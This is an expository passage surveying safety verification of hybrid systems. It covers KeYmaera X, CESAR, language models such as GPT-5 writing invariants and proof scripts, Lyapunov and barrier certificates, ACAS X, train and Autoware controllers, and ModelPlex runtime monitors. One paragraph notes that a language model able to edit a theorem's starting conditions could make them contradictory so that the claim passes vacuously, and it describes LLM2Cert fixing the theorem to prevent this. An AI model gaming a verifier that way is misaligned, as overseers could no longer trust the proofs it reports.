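The automatic search took 1.7 seconds on average for the nonlinear problems it solved. Most of these were therefore solved well within the time limit, and a longer limit alone would probably not help solve many more.

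People also fail to find invariants. In the same competition, users of HHLPy, a newer relative of the HHL prover, wrote all the invariants by hand and named the proof rule for each differential equation. They proved 103 of the 141 nonlinear problems, and for most of the others they had not found suitable invariants. Scripts in KeYmaera X proved 101. So even with expert help, each tool left more than a quarter of these problems unsolved in 2026, although none of the problems contains a loop.

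In one of the larger HHLPy examples, a controller keeps the water in a tank between two levels by switching a valve, which makes the level rise at a rate of 10 or fall at a rate of 10 or 8. Mitsch and colleagues found that no single differential invariant covers all three cases, so they split the motion into three and wrote separate bounds for each. Seeing where to split was the only creative step the experts contributed, and HHLPy then generated over 690 arithmetic conditions from the bounds and proved all of them automatically.

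Mitsch and colleagues note that the improvements have not yet carried over to the case studies, where the automatic mode proved five of eight in both years. Larger systems are even harder. Kabra and colleagues report that in a separate 2026 test, KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of five demanding case studies, which included a chemical reactor and a train with air brakes.

### Loop invariants as fixed points

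A failed attempt to prove a loop invariant yields a new candidate. The search starts with the safety property as the candidate. If the Step condition fails, quantifier elimination turns the unproved part into a condition on the variables, which the search adds to the candidate before trying again. The search stops when it reaches a fixed point, where a round adds nothing new, because the candidate is then inductive. Pegasus's saturation loop, which comes from a 2009 article by Platzer and Edmund Clarke on computing invariants as fixed points, also strengthens a formula in rounds, but it adds only facts it has already proved.

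For the car from the earlier sections, the first candidate is `x ≤ m`. Step fails because the candidate lacks the condition that the car must not pass m while it brakes for ε seconds. After n rounds, the candidate means that the car would not pass m if it braked for the next nε seconds.

With b = 5 and ε = 0.5, the car loses 2.5 metres per second in each interval. After eight rounds the candidate is correct for all speeds up to 20 metres per second, since such a car has stopped by then. If the model limited the speed to 50 metres per second, the search would finish after 20 rounds. But the model has no speed limit, so every round adds a condition for still faster cars, and the search never ends. It approaches an invariant that is a single inequality, `v² ≤ 2b(m − x)`.

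Every condition that this search adds is necessary for safety. If a starting state violates the candidate in any round, the system is unsafe, so no invariant could prove it safe. The search unrolls the loop as in an earlier section, but it simplifies the result to a formula each round, which makes it possible to detect when the result stops changing.

### Computing the invariant and the safe actions together

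The methods so far take the controller as given and search for an invariant that proves it safe. Engineers often start without a complete controller. They know what the machine can do and what must not happen, but not when each action is safe. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that computes both the loop invariant and the conditions under which each action is safe.

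The input is a model with blanks. Their main example is a train that must stay before the end of its released track. In the notation for the car, it is

```
□₀ → [ ( ((?□₁; a := A) ∪ (?□₂; a := −b)); motion )* ] x < m
```

The first blank is the loop invariant, and the others are the conditions for accelerating and braking. The model assumes that A, b and the reaction time ε are positive and that the train never rolls backwards. The filled-in model is a control envelope, meaning that any controller that chooses only among the permitted actions is safe.

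In a solution, the formula in □₀ must be a loop invariant that proves the claim, and at least one action must be permitted in every state where the formula is true. Setting □₀ to "false" meets both requirements but is useless. No train may ever start, and the claim is true only because there are no cases to check. CESAR therefore looks for the solution with the largest invariant and, among those, the one that permits the most actions.

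To describe the best invariant, Kabra and colleagues use a game. Differential game logic extends dL with choices for two opposing players. For example, the formula

`[(v := 1 ∩ v := −1); x′ = v] x ≠ 0`

lets one player choose the direction, marked by ∩, and lets the other decide how long the motion lasts. The first player wants to avoid x = 0 and can do so from every other position by moving away from it. At x = 0 the second player wins by stopping at once.

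In the train's game, the first player chooses between accelerating and braking in every round, and the second player chooses the duration of each motion and the number of rounds:

`I  =  [((a := A ∩ a := −b); motion)*] x < m`

This formula is true exactly in those states from which some way of driving keeps the train safe forever. It resembles the formula `[α*]P` from the completeness proof, which is also the best possible invariant and also useless until someone removes the loop. CESAR removes it by making the game harder for the controller:

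1. It allows the controller only one action, braking. A state that is safe under this restriction is also safe without it.
2. Braking again in every round has the same effect as braking once with no time limit. This replaces the loop with a single motion.
3. Solving the motion and eliminating the time leaves `m − x > v²/2b`, which fills □₀.
4. An action is permitted if one round of it keeps this invariant true. For acceleration the calculation gives `m − x > vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/2b`, and for braking it gives "true".

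Apart from the strict inequalities, these are the stopping distance and the test we derived by hand for the car. The fixed-point search needed more rounds for faster vehicles, but the second step covers all speeds at once.

For the train, it is enough to consider only braking, since a train that can't stop by braking can't stop at all. In other systems the controller has to switch. For example, a robot driving towards the end of a corridor with an exit on one side may hit the end wall if it drives straight on and the side wall if it turns now, so it is safe only if it first drives on and then turns. CESAR allows the controller to switch up to n times and computes the states that are safe with that many switches. The invariant can only grow as n increases, and by analysing the game from the opponent's side as well, CESAR can sometimes show that the invariant is as large as possible.

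A limited number of switches is not always enough. Suppose a cart must stay between −2 and 2 and always moves left or right at speed 1. It can stay safe forever by turning around repeatedly, but under any fixed limit on switches it would eventually leave the range after the last one. The method would therefore find no safe states, although `−2 ≤ x ≤ 2` is an invariant of a simple controller that turns the cart around in time.

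## Can language models and neural networks supply the invariants?

Proposing an invariant takes insight, but checking one is mechanical, at least when the equations are polynomial. This suits language models, which often produce useful ideas but also make confident mistakes. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* that an invented invariant may mislead a developer who trusts it, but a sound verifier rejects it. A wrong proposal therefore only wastes time, like a wrong guess from Pegasus.

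This holds only as long as the model can't change the claim. If it could edit the starting conditions, it could make them contradictory, and the claim would then be valid because no state satisfies them. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a language model write only the body of a proof. The definitions and the theorem stay fixed, and the program rejects any proof that adds an axiom or leaves a gap.

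### GPT-5 as a proof writer for KeYmaera X

In March 2026, Kabra and colleagues tested whether GPT-5, a model from 2025, could prove hybrid systems safe. It had to write complete proof scripts, which name every invariant, cut and proof rule in order. Few such scripts exist online, so the model had little to learn from. Their program works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the formula and describes who controls which action and how the system behaves in its different modes.
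2. It writes a proof script, using a guide to the script language and a summary of earlier attempts.
3. KeYmaera X runs the script. If the proof is incomplete, the output shows where it got stuck.
4. GPT-5 condenses the failed attempt and the previous summary into a new summary, with suggestions, and returns to step 2.

The researchers built five case studies, the same five that KeYmaera X's own automation could not solve:

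- **Predators and prey.** A forest department must keep both populations above a minimum by adding animals at unpredictable times.
- **Train.** A train with speed-dependent resistance and slowly building air brakes must stop in time.
- **Chemical reactor.** The temperature must stay below a limit, whatever an unknown controller does.
- **Coolant.** A cooling system must absorb enough heat before a deadline without using too much coolant. A human expert needed three days to prove this case by hand.
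- **Oscillators.** Someone must choose starting values for two coupled oscillators so that the sum of their positions never exceeds a limit.

GPT-5 attempted each of the five cases in two sets of four parallel runs. A set ended with its first proof or after 12 dollars' worth of calls. GPT-5 proved two of the five cases when each prompt listed all earlier scripts and their results, and all five when it worked from summaries. Nine of the ten sets with summaries found a proof, compared with four of the ten without them, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The two sets together cost between 6 and 16 dollars per case.

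### The predator–prey proof

The populations, x prey and y predators, follow the equations

`x′ = ax − bxy,  y′ = dxy − gy`

where a is the growth rate of the prey, g is the death rate of the predators, and b and d describe the effects of hunting. The department can add animals but not remove them. An opponent decides how long each wait lasts and how many rounds there are, so a computation over a fixed time span can't settle the question.

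The solution is to find populations that do not change. Factoring the equations gives x′ = x(a − by) and y′ = y(dx − g), and both rates are zero at x = g/d and y = a/b. With a = 2, b = 0.1, d = 0.01 and g = 1, this equilibrium is 100 prey and 20 predators. A department with 70 prey and 15 predators adds 30 prey and 5 predators, and the populations then stay constant until the next round, however long that takes.

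The loop invariant is

`x_min ≤ x ≤ g/d  ∧  y_min ≤ y ≤ a/b`

together with the conditions that all four constants are positive and that the equilibrium lies above the minimum populations. The upper bounds ensure that the department never has to remove animals.

The proof must also show that the populations stay at the equilibrium. The dI rule fails for `x = g/d` because it requires x′ to be zero in every state. GPT-5's script therefore introduced the equations p = 0 and q = 0, with p = dx − g and q = a − by. Their Lie derivatives are

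```
p′ =  dx·q
q′ = −by·p
```

Each polynomial's derivative is a multiple of the other polynomial, so if both polynomials start at zero, they stay at zero. KeYmaera X has a rule for this, dRI, based on the differential radical invariants from an earlier section. The finished script has 49 lines, including some that prove 1 = 1 to work around a bug in KeYmaera X.

The department's strategy needs exact numbers. After a small error, the populations circle the equilibrium, so there may be more than g/d prey when the next round begins. The invariant is then false, although the populations may still be safe.

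### How much five cases show

KeYmaera X checked all five proofs, so these results are not in doubt, but they are weaker evidence of how GPT-5 would do on other problems. If it could solve 55 percent of comparable problems, it would still solve five out of five about one time in twenty. The researchers also designed the cases to be beyond existing automation, so that automation's score of 0 out of 5 does not measure how good it is. The nonlinear ARCH-COMP problems would allow a fairer comparison, but Kabra and colleagues did not run GPT-5 on them.

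Several of the claims also contained most of the invariant. In the reactor, let u be the amount of one reactant and T the temperature. The reaction uses up u at a rate proportional to k and raises T at a rate proportional to h, so kT + hu never changes. If this reactant runs out first, the claim's starting condition is

`kT + hu ≤ k·T_max`

This is already an invariant, and it implies T ≤ T_max because u cannot be negative. The train's starting condition likewise contains its stopping distance. The oscillator claim can be solved easily without a long formula, because if both oscillators start at rest at position zero, neither ever moves.

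In a second experiment, the researchers removed most of these starting conditions, and GPT-5 had to find them along with rules for the controller. The program works backward through the model. It computes the easy conditions itself and has GPT-5 guess the others, including the loop invariants. The solver Z3 or KeYmaera X checks each guess. If a check fails, GPT-5 chooses whether to attempt a more elaborate proof or replace an earlier guess.

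This method solved four of the five cases with four runs and 10 dollars per case. It solved two without the choice after a failed check, and an earlier tool that extends CESAR's symbolic search to games solved none. The method ran out of budget on the coolant case, which has by far the longest starting condition.

People still supplied the physical ideas in this experiment. They told GPT-5 in plain English to bring the populations to equilibrium as soon as possible, or to keep the oscillators in antiphase, so that one always mirrors the other. GPT-5 turned these ideas into exact formulas, which is a large part of the work but did not require the insight.

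### Loop invariants for ordinary software

Researchers have tested language models on far more loops from ordinary programs than from cyber-physical systems. The conditions are the same as for the car (Start, Step and Goal), except that the loop body contains no differential equations and the proof of Goal may also use the fact that the loop has ended.

Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, use the basic method. A model reads a short C program and proposes an invariant, and Z3 looks for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it finds one, the model receives that state and tries again. (They print the three conditions as a single query, which would accept every proposal, since no state can make the invariant both false, to violate Start, and true, to violate Step. The rest of their description makes clear that Z3 checks the conditions separately.)

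*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) measured how much instructions and worked examples help language models generate invariants. *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combined a model with a symbolic search. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether model-generated invariants help a strong solver that can already find its own.

| Study | Model | Test set | Solved |
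|---|---|---|---|
| Akhond and colleagues | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 210 loops | 78 percent |
| Bharti and colleagues | o1, o1-mini (2024), o3-mini (2025) | 133 loops | 133 with each model |
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 866 programs | 710 |
| Pirzada and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 499 programs | 431 |
| Fan and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | 367 linear and 50 nonlinear loops | 349 and 47 |

These rates are not directly comparable, partly because the models and prompts differ. o1 solved all 133 loops in the Code2Inv set with its first proposal for each, while an earlier tool using GPT-4 solved 107. On a corrected version of the set, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 70 without symbolic help. The set has been public since 2018, so some models may have seen its answers during training.

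Step is the hardest condition for models too. When Akhond and colleagues gave GPT-4o one condition at a time, it satisfied Start in 45 percent of cases, Goal in 40 percent and Step in 15 percent. It repaired at most 16 percent of its failed invariants, even when given the values that had violated them.

Language models solve many more loops when combined with symbolic search. DeepSeek V3.2 alone solved 195 of the 367 linear loops, and Fan and colleagues solved 349 by having it propose only small comparisons between variables. A search program combines these comparisons into lemmas and proves them in order, using each proved lemma to prove the next, as a differential cut does for differential equations. For one program, the search built seven lemmas from 91 comparisons. Even with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the tool solved 326 of the linear loops. Pirzada and colleagues solved 75 of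 their 499 programs without calling a model.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on programs averaging 52 lines, compared with about 18 in some older test sets. For 710 of them, GPT-5.2 proposed an invariant that the solver could prove and use, but the solver alone solved 709 of these within the same 500-second limit. With a 60-second limit, GPT-5.2 added 21 programs to those the solver solved alone, so in this test it mainly saved time. On a separate set of hard programs, none of which the solver alone could solve in ten minutes, GPT-5.2 solved 24.

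An invariant can be true and still useless. In one of the researchers' examples, the claim is that x is never 700. The formula `x > 0` is a correct invariant but doesn't help, whereas "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" proves the claim immediately, because 700 leaves remainder 0. They also examined 50 attempts that had run out of time. Only 7 of the 50 invariants were wrong, but in 23 of the attempts GPT-5.2 or another leading model had restated the claim, exactly or nearly so. The claim itself did not work as an invariant for the car either.

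Failed attempts can also serve as training material. *Learning from Mutants* (2026) describes a method that damages correct invariants on purpose and trains small models to repair them. A similar method might help with KeYmaera X, because scripts for it are scarce.

### Lyapunov functions

For motion, researchers have mostly worked on Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates. A Lyapunov function V is zero at a resting point and positive elsewhere, and it never increases during the motion. Engineers use it to show that a system stays near the resting point. For every small positive c, the part of the region `V ≤ c` near that point is an invariant.

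In 2024, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to propose Lyapunov functions. Training required many systems with known Lyapunov functions. A program can easily generate these by first choosing a function V and then constructing equations under which V does not increase.

A transformer that writes the whole formula also has to get every coefficient right. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, therefore have a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, propose only the terms, such as x² or x·eˣ. Once the terms are fixed, V and its Lie derivative depend linearly on the coefficients, so a standard optimisation program can compute them. In November 2026 they reported these results, with 300 seconds per system:

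| Method | 109 published systems | 600 generated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B with optimisation | 92 | 326 |
| SOSTOOLS, a sum-of-squares program | 68 | 174 |
| The 2024 transformer, complete formulas | 41 | 141 |
| The 2024 transformer, terms only | 59 | 263 |

SOSTOOLS can handle only the 400 polynomial systems among the 600. Some accepted functions passed only numerical tests, so not all of the table's results are backed by proofs.

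One of the systems is `x′ = −6x + 2y, y′ = 2x − 6y − 2y³`. A textbook gives the sum of the squares of the two right-hand sides as its Lyapunov function. The program found `x⁴ + y⁴`, whose Lie derivative is

`−24x⁴ + 8x³y + 8xy³ − 24y⁴ − 8y⁶`

The two mixed terms together are never larger than 8x⁴ + 8y⁴, so the derivative is never positive.

### Barrier certificates from language models

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 systems with one to eight variables. From a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 found a valid barrier certificate for 41 systems and GPT-4o for 17. With solved examples of similar systems and feedback from solvers, the totals rose to 90 and 46. Many of the systems may be easy for someone who knows the right shape. For one with four variables, the answer was a ball around the resting point.

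In October 2026, Cao and colleagues reported 81 certificates for 105 systems, compared with 63 from single proposals without feedback. Their benchmark includes equations with sines and cosines, where no procedure is guaranteed to decide the arithmetic, so a language model also writes proofs for the theorem prover Lean when the solvers fail.

In one example, a controller has to keep a point that starts near the origin away from a distant region:

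```
x′ = y − x/(1 + x²)
y′ = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ − y/(1 + y²)
```

The model proposed the controller, which contributes the two fractions, and the unit disc as the invariant. The disc is an invariant if `1 − x² − y²` increases wherever the point is on the edge. Its rate of increase is

`2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) + (0.2x² − 1.4)xy + 0.4(1 + cos x)y²`

The solver that could handle the cosine timed out. On its third attempt, the model found a Lean proof that needs only 1 + cos x ≥ 0. On the unit circle, the first two terms sum to at least 1, the third is at least −0.7, and the last is never negative, so the rate is at least 0.3.

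Of the 81 certificates, solvers alone could verify all 41 for polynomial systems but only 18 of the 40 for non-polynomial systems. So checking a certificate can itself require ingenuity when the system is non-polynomial.

### Neural networks as certificates

A neural network can also serve as the barrier certificate, which is a function that takes a state and returns a number. This avoids having to choose a template, because networks can approximate any continuous function. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Training adjusts the network until it satisfies the conditions on a sample of states. A verifier then checks all states, and any state it finds that violates a condition is added to the sample for further training.

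Verification is the bottleneck. Many of these networks consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear on each of many pieces of the state space, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives an exact condition for these networks, so a failed check shows that the certificate is wrong.

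Other tools weaken the conditions to make verification feasible, for example by ignoring a small region around the resting point or allowing a numerical tolerance. Cao and colleagues ran five earlier tools, most of them based on neural networks, on the 51 systems that at least one of the tools supports. The tools certified 19 systems under their own conditions, but only 11 of these certificates met the exact conditions.

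Most of these methods scale poorly with the number of variables. If a verifier divides each variable's range into ten intervals, it must check a million cells for six variables and a trillion for twelve. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) avoids this growth for monotone systems, in which raising one variable never lowers any variable at the next step. Many traffic networks are monotone, for example, because adding cars now never reduces the number of cars later.

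If the certificate also never decreases when a variable rises, the top corner of each cell leads to the largest certificate value one step later, so a single simulation from that corner covers the whole cell. The method also requires that raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe. Under some further conditions on the cells, the number of simulations grows only linearly with the number of variables. The method certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659.

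The method works for systems that change in discrete steps, and it relies on the engineer knowing that the system is monotone. Even the car from the earlier sections is not monotone if it accelerates whenever its test allows. A car closer to the light has to brake sooner, so a higher position now can mean a lower speed later.

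## Which real controllers have been proved safe, and does the proof hold for the machine?

Researchers have used KeYmaera X to prove safety properties of controllers for aircraft, freight trains, mobile robots and self-driving cars. In the projects described here, people worked out the main invariant from the physics, and the prover checked it. A proof covers only the model, so the researchers also had to find out how closely the real controller follows it.

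### Advice to pilots: ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed TCAS. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X issues an advisory telling the pilot to climb, descend or stay within a range of vertical speeds. It never tells the pilot to turn. The aim is to prevent near collisions, in which the intruder is within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

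The core of ACAS X is a table, computed in advance by optimisation, that gives each advisory a score in billions of sample situations. A hybrid program containing the whole table would be far too large to verify. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore worked out, for each advisory, a region of states in which following it is safe (*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, 2016). They proved the regions correct and then compared them with the table.

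In their simplest model, the two aircraft fly straight towards each other. Let r be the horizontal distance, s the closing speed, h the height of the intruder above the pilot's own aircraft, and v the own aircraft's vertical speed relative to the intruder. For an advisory to climb at a speed of at least v₀, the motion is

`r′ = −s,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a  &  v ≥ v₀ ∨ a ≥ a₀`

The domain constraint requires the pilot to comply with the advisory, so the aircraft must either already be climbing fast enough or be accelerating upwards at a₀ (typically a quarter of gravity) or more. The pilot may choose any acceleration within these limits. The constraint excludes runs in which the pilot ignores the advisory, so the proof does not cover them. The model also assumes that the intruder keeps its vertical speed.

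The weakest way to comply is to accelerate at exactly a₀ until the speed is v₀ and then hold that speed. Let N(t) be the height that the aircraft has gained after t seconds on this path. The key part of the invariant is

`for all t ≥ 0:   |r − s·t| > 500  ∨  h < N(t) − 100`

This means that if the pilot complies as weakly as allowed, the intruder is always either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below. A pilot who climbs harder ends up above this weakest path, so the intruder is even further below. This invariant needs to cover only the weakest path, because the researchers recognised it as the worst case, whereas the invariant `[α*]P` from the completeness proof covers everything the pilot might do.

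The formula is convenient for proofs, but its "for all t" makes it slow to evaluate, and the comparison with the table required billions of evaluations. Jeannin and colleagues therefore wrote a second version without quantifiers, which splits the region's boundary into six cases. Quantifier elimination could in theory have produced it, but not in a reasonable time, so they derived it by hand from the geometry and proved the two versions equivalent. Their first proof attempt had used the quantifier-free version throughout and was much harder.

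Most of the work was simplifying arithmetic with up to 18 variables, and people wrote the proof scripts by hand. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human effort at hundreds of hours and presents a method that generates the explicit region automatically from the path. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X theorem to show how a safety proof can carry over from one version of a formula to another without being repeated.

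### Unsafe advisories in the table

The comparison covered the 648 billion situations for which the table stores scores and used 16 combinations of pilot reaction times and accelerations. It took about eight days on a cluster of ten 48-core computers. Jeannin and colleagues counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed their condition and another advisory would have passed.

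In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at 33 feet per second. If neither aircraft maneuvers, they pass each other after 20 seconds. By then the pilot has climbed 660 feet and the intruder has descended to 100 feet above the pilot's starting height, so the pilot passes 560 feet above the intruder.

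ACAS X advised the pilot not to climb. A pilot who obeys at once, decelerating at a quarter of gravity, climbs about 68 feet more before levelling off, and the intruder then passes about 32 feet above. The advisory causes the near collision unless a later one corrects it. The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was already changing it.

The first condition required every advisory to be safe if the pilot followed it forever. The table's choice failed this condition in about 15 billion of the 196 billion situations in which no advisory was yet in force. The designers considered many of these failures false alarms because the condition was stricter than they intended. ACAS X deliberately starts with mild advisories to avoid disturbing pilots, and issues stronger ones if the aircraft keep approaching.

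Jeannin and colleagues then proved a second condition, "safeable", which an advisory meets if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. Depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations, between 32 million and 899 million situations failed this check. In one of them, the pilot descends at 2,000 feet per minute with the intruder 300 feet above and descending at 3,000. The table advises the pilot to keep descending. Even the strongest advisory to descend, 2,500 feet per minute, would not outrun the intruder. An advisory to climb would have let the two aircraft exchange heights while still far apart horizontally.

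The regions are sufficient for safety, but Jeannin and colleagues did not prove them necessary, so failing the check does not prove that a collision can happen. They describe harmless situations outside the regions, and they gave the failures to the ACAS X team as test cases.

Passing the check is also weaker than a proof about ACAS X, because ACAS X interpolates between the stored situations and the check gives no guarantee for the values in between. The check also assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. It is therefore a very thorough test of the table against the theorem, which covers the regions.

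### Freight trains on hills

The safety claim for a freight train is the same as for the car: it must not pass the end of the track released to it. But the train's brakes work by air pressure, which takes time to travel along the train, so the braking force builds up gradually. Slopes, curves and air resistance also change the stopping distance.

According to the Federal Railroad Administration (2013), programs that predict a train's stopping distance and apply the brakes had braked so early that they interfered with normal operation. *Formal Verification of Train Control with Air Pressure Brakes*, by Mitsch, Gario and colleagues, describes the agency's requirements, which limit both overshooting and stopping short. A train must stay within its limit with a probability of 99.9995 percent. It should also stop no more than 500 feet short of that limit if it was travelling below 30 miles per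 hour, or 1,000 feet if it was faster.

Their article, which Siemens funded, deals with flat track. Its simpler model treats the air brakes as having no effect until they reach full force, and a more accurate one lets the force grow steadily. Both are safe, but the first makes trains brake earlier than necessary. KeYmaera X helped to find one of the conditions. The researchers gave it a false formula, in which a train using its ordinary brakes always meets a speed limit d from a point e onwards. It returned the condition under which the formula is true:

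`(v² − d²)·m  ≤  2F·(e − z)`

Here z is the train's position, v its speed, m its mass and F the braking force. With d = 0, this is the stopping distance again.

Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, later included slopes, curves and resistance. Their first loop invariant requires the remaining track to be at least

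`v² / (2(b − s))`

where b is the locomotive's braking rate and s the acceleration that the steepest permitted downhill slope causes. A train that meets this condition can stop even if the whole remaining track runs downhill at the steepest slope. Suppose a train travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. On flat track it needs 400 metres. A slope of 1 percent adds an acceleration of about 0.1, which makes it 500 metres.

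This condition is safe but wasteful, so the researchers refined it in three steps.

The controller knows the current slope under the train and how quickly the slope can change along the track. But how much the slope changes before the next decision depends on the train's speed, which in turn depends on the slope. The proof avoids this circularity by first assuming the steepest slope to get a rough limit on the speed. It uses that limit to bound the change in slope, then computes a better limit on the speed.

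The proof for air brakes splits the train's motion into three cases: the brakes are at full force, they will reach full force before the train stops, or the train will stop first.

The exact speed of a train with air resistance involves a tangent function, which would make the arithmetic undecidable, so the controller estimates the speed with a polynomial instead. To prove that the polynomial never underestimates the speed, Kabra and colleagues add a "ghost" train to the proof, identical to the real one but always running on the worst possible track. Whenever both have the same speed, the ghost accelerates more, so the real train never becomes faster than the ghost.

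The researchers derived all these bounds by hand, and KeYmaera X checked them. In the air-brake proof, the invariant for the motion during free driving consists of 14 formulas, most of them conditions that some estimate is still an upper bound. The proof leaves the slope of the track and most constants symbolic, so a railway can fill in the values for its own trains and track without a new proof.

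Kabra and colleagues then ran simulations to compare their controller with an existing one, which predicts the stopping distance numerically in small steps. For a loaded train travelling at 60 miles per hour through a dip in the track, the prediction was too short for 19 of 400 stopping points. The existing controller normally adds a large safety margin to cover such errors. At one of the 19 points, it stopped the train 2,021 feet early with the margin and 9 feet too late without it. The verified controller needed no margin and stopped the train 332 feet early.

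The comparison also included trains that the theorem does not cover. The proof assumes that the locomotive can hold the train on the steepest slope without air brakes. A simulated train with a weaker locomotive began to roll on a 3 percent slope while the air brakes were still building up force, and it had too little track left to stop.

### Robots and self-driving cars

A robot among people cannot rule out every contact, since somebody may walk into it while it stands still. A reasonable claim is that the robot is never moving when contact happens. Suppose it drives straight at speed v, can brake at rate b, and a person may approach at up to V. Braking takes v/b seconds, in which the person covers V·v/b. So the invariant for the distance d is

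`v = 0  ∨  d > v²/2b + V·v/b`

While the robot brakes, the right side falls at the rate v + V, and the distance cannot fall faster. A robot moving at 2 metres per second with b = 2, near a person walking at 1.5 metres per second, needs 1 metre for its own braking and 1.5 metres for the person's movement. As with the car, the test for accelerating must also allow for the reaction time.

Stefan Mitsch, Khalil Ghorbal and colleagues verified obstacle avoidance and navigation for ground robots in 2017. In 2019 Rose Bohrer and colleagues verified a robot that drives towards a given point, called a waypoint. Daisuke Ishii adapted the 2019 model to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*.

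Ishii's model covers the part of Autoware that follows a planned path. It selects a waypoint on the path and computes steering and acceleration. In ordinary map coordinates the equations contain sines and cosines of the car's direction. Describing the waypoint's position (x, y) as seen from the car removes them:

`x′ = v(ky − 1),  y′ = −vkx,  v′ = a`

k is the curvature of the car's path, which is zero when the car drives straight. The model lets the controller choose any k and a that pass certain tests, so it leaves out Autoware's actual formulas for steering and speed.

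One part of the invariant keeps the waypoint close to the arc on which the car is driving. It works because the quantity

`k(x² + y²)/2 − y`

never changes while the curvature is constant. Its Lie derivative is `k·(−vx) + vkx`, which is zero. The quantity is zero if the waypoint lies exactly on the arc, and the invariant limits how far it may be from zero. The other part says that the car is already within the desired range of speeds or still has enough distance to get there.

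Ishii had to write the proof from scratch because the 2019 proof used commands that newer versions of KeYmaera X no longer have. After Ishii split the problem into cases, the automatic dI step proved most of the safety part. The conditions on speed needed further case splits and some algebra by hand. Ishii also proved that the car can reach the waypoint.

To compare the model with the software, Ishii recorded Autoware driving 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in two simulators. A script then checked whether each stretch of driving satisfied the conditions in the proof and whether the car reached its target. These are the results for a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed:

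| Stretch of driving | Simple simulator | More detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions of the proof not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions met, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions met, target missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Condition violated, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Condition violated, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The zeros in the third row support the model, but they do not follow from the proof. The theorem about reaching the waypoint is a diamond formula, so it guarantees only that some choice of accelerations gets the car there, and Autoware may choose different ones. In the more detailed simulator, about one stretch in five fell outside the theorem's conditions, and 19 of the 163 routes failed and left no data.

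### Checking the model while the machine runs

Ishii's script is a handmade version of ModelPlex, a method Mitsch and Platzer developed for KeYmaera X. ModelPlex turns a verified model into a monitor, a test that runs on the machine. The monitor compares the values before and after each step to check whether the model allows the change. If it does, the safety proof applies to what the machine did. If not, the machine switches to a fallback, such as braking.

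The test comes from a diamond formula. For the car's controller, the question is whether some run of the program leads from the old values to the new ones, which we mark with a plus sign:

`⟨(?safe; a := A) ∪ a := −b⟩ (a = a⁺ ∧ x = x⁺ ∧ v = v⁺)`

The axioms for diamonds mirror those for boxes. A choice becomes "or", and a test becomes "and". The program disappears, and what remains is

`((safe ∧ a⁺ = A) ∨ a⁺ = −b)  ∧  x⁺ = x  ∧  v⁺ = v`

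A computer can evaluate this at every step. With b = 5, A = 2 and a reaction time of half a second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 17.35 metres to pass the test for accelerating. If only 15 metres remain and the controller commands acceleration, the monitor rejects the command and the car brakes instead. It can stop in 10 metres, which is within the distance left.

The controller can be any program, because the monitor checks only its decisions. A person needs to verify only the simple model and the fallback. This works as long as a safe fallback exists. For the car, the loop invariant guarantees that braking is safe. Aircraft have no such universal fallback, and in more than 10 billion of the ACAS X situations no advisory passed the proved conditions.

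ModelPlex can also check the physics. Platzer gives the bouncing ball as an example. The verified model assumed c = 1, that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Leaving out some conditions on signs, the monitor for one pass of the loop requires

`2g(x⁺ − x)  =  v² − (v⁺)²`

so that any height the ball loses turns fully into speed. Take g = 10 and drop a ball from 1.25 metres. It hits the ground at 5 metres per second and, according to the model, leaves at 5. A real ball might leave at 4. The left side is then −25 and the right side −16, so the monitor reports a violation at the first bounce.

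The ball won't rise too high, since it has lost energy, but the theorem with c = 1 no longer applies to it. A better model lets c take any value between 0 and 1 at each bounce. The weaker invariant from the section on loops still proves the claim for this model, and the model's monitor accepts the bounce. Air resistance and measurement errors would need similar allowances. Mitsch and Platzer have extended ModelPlex to sensors with limited errors.

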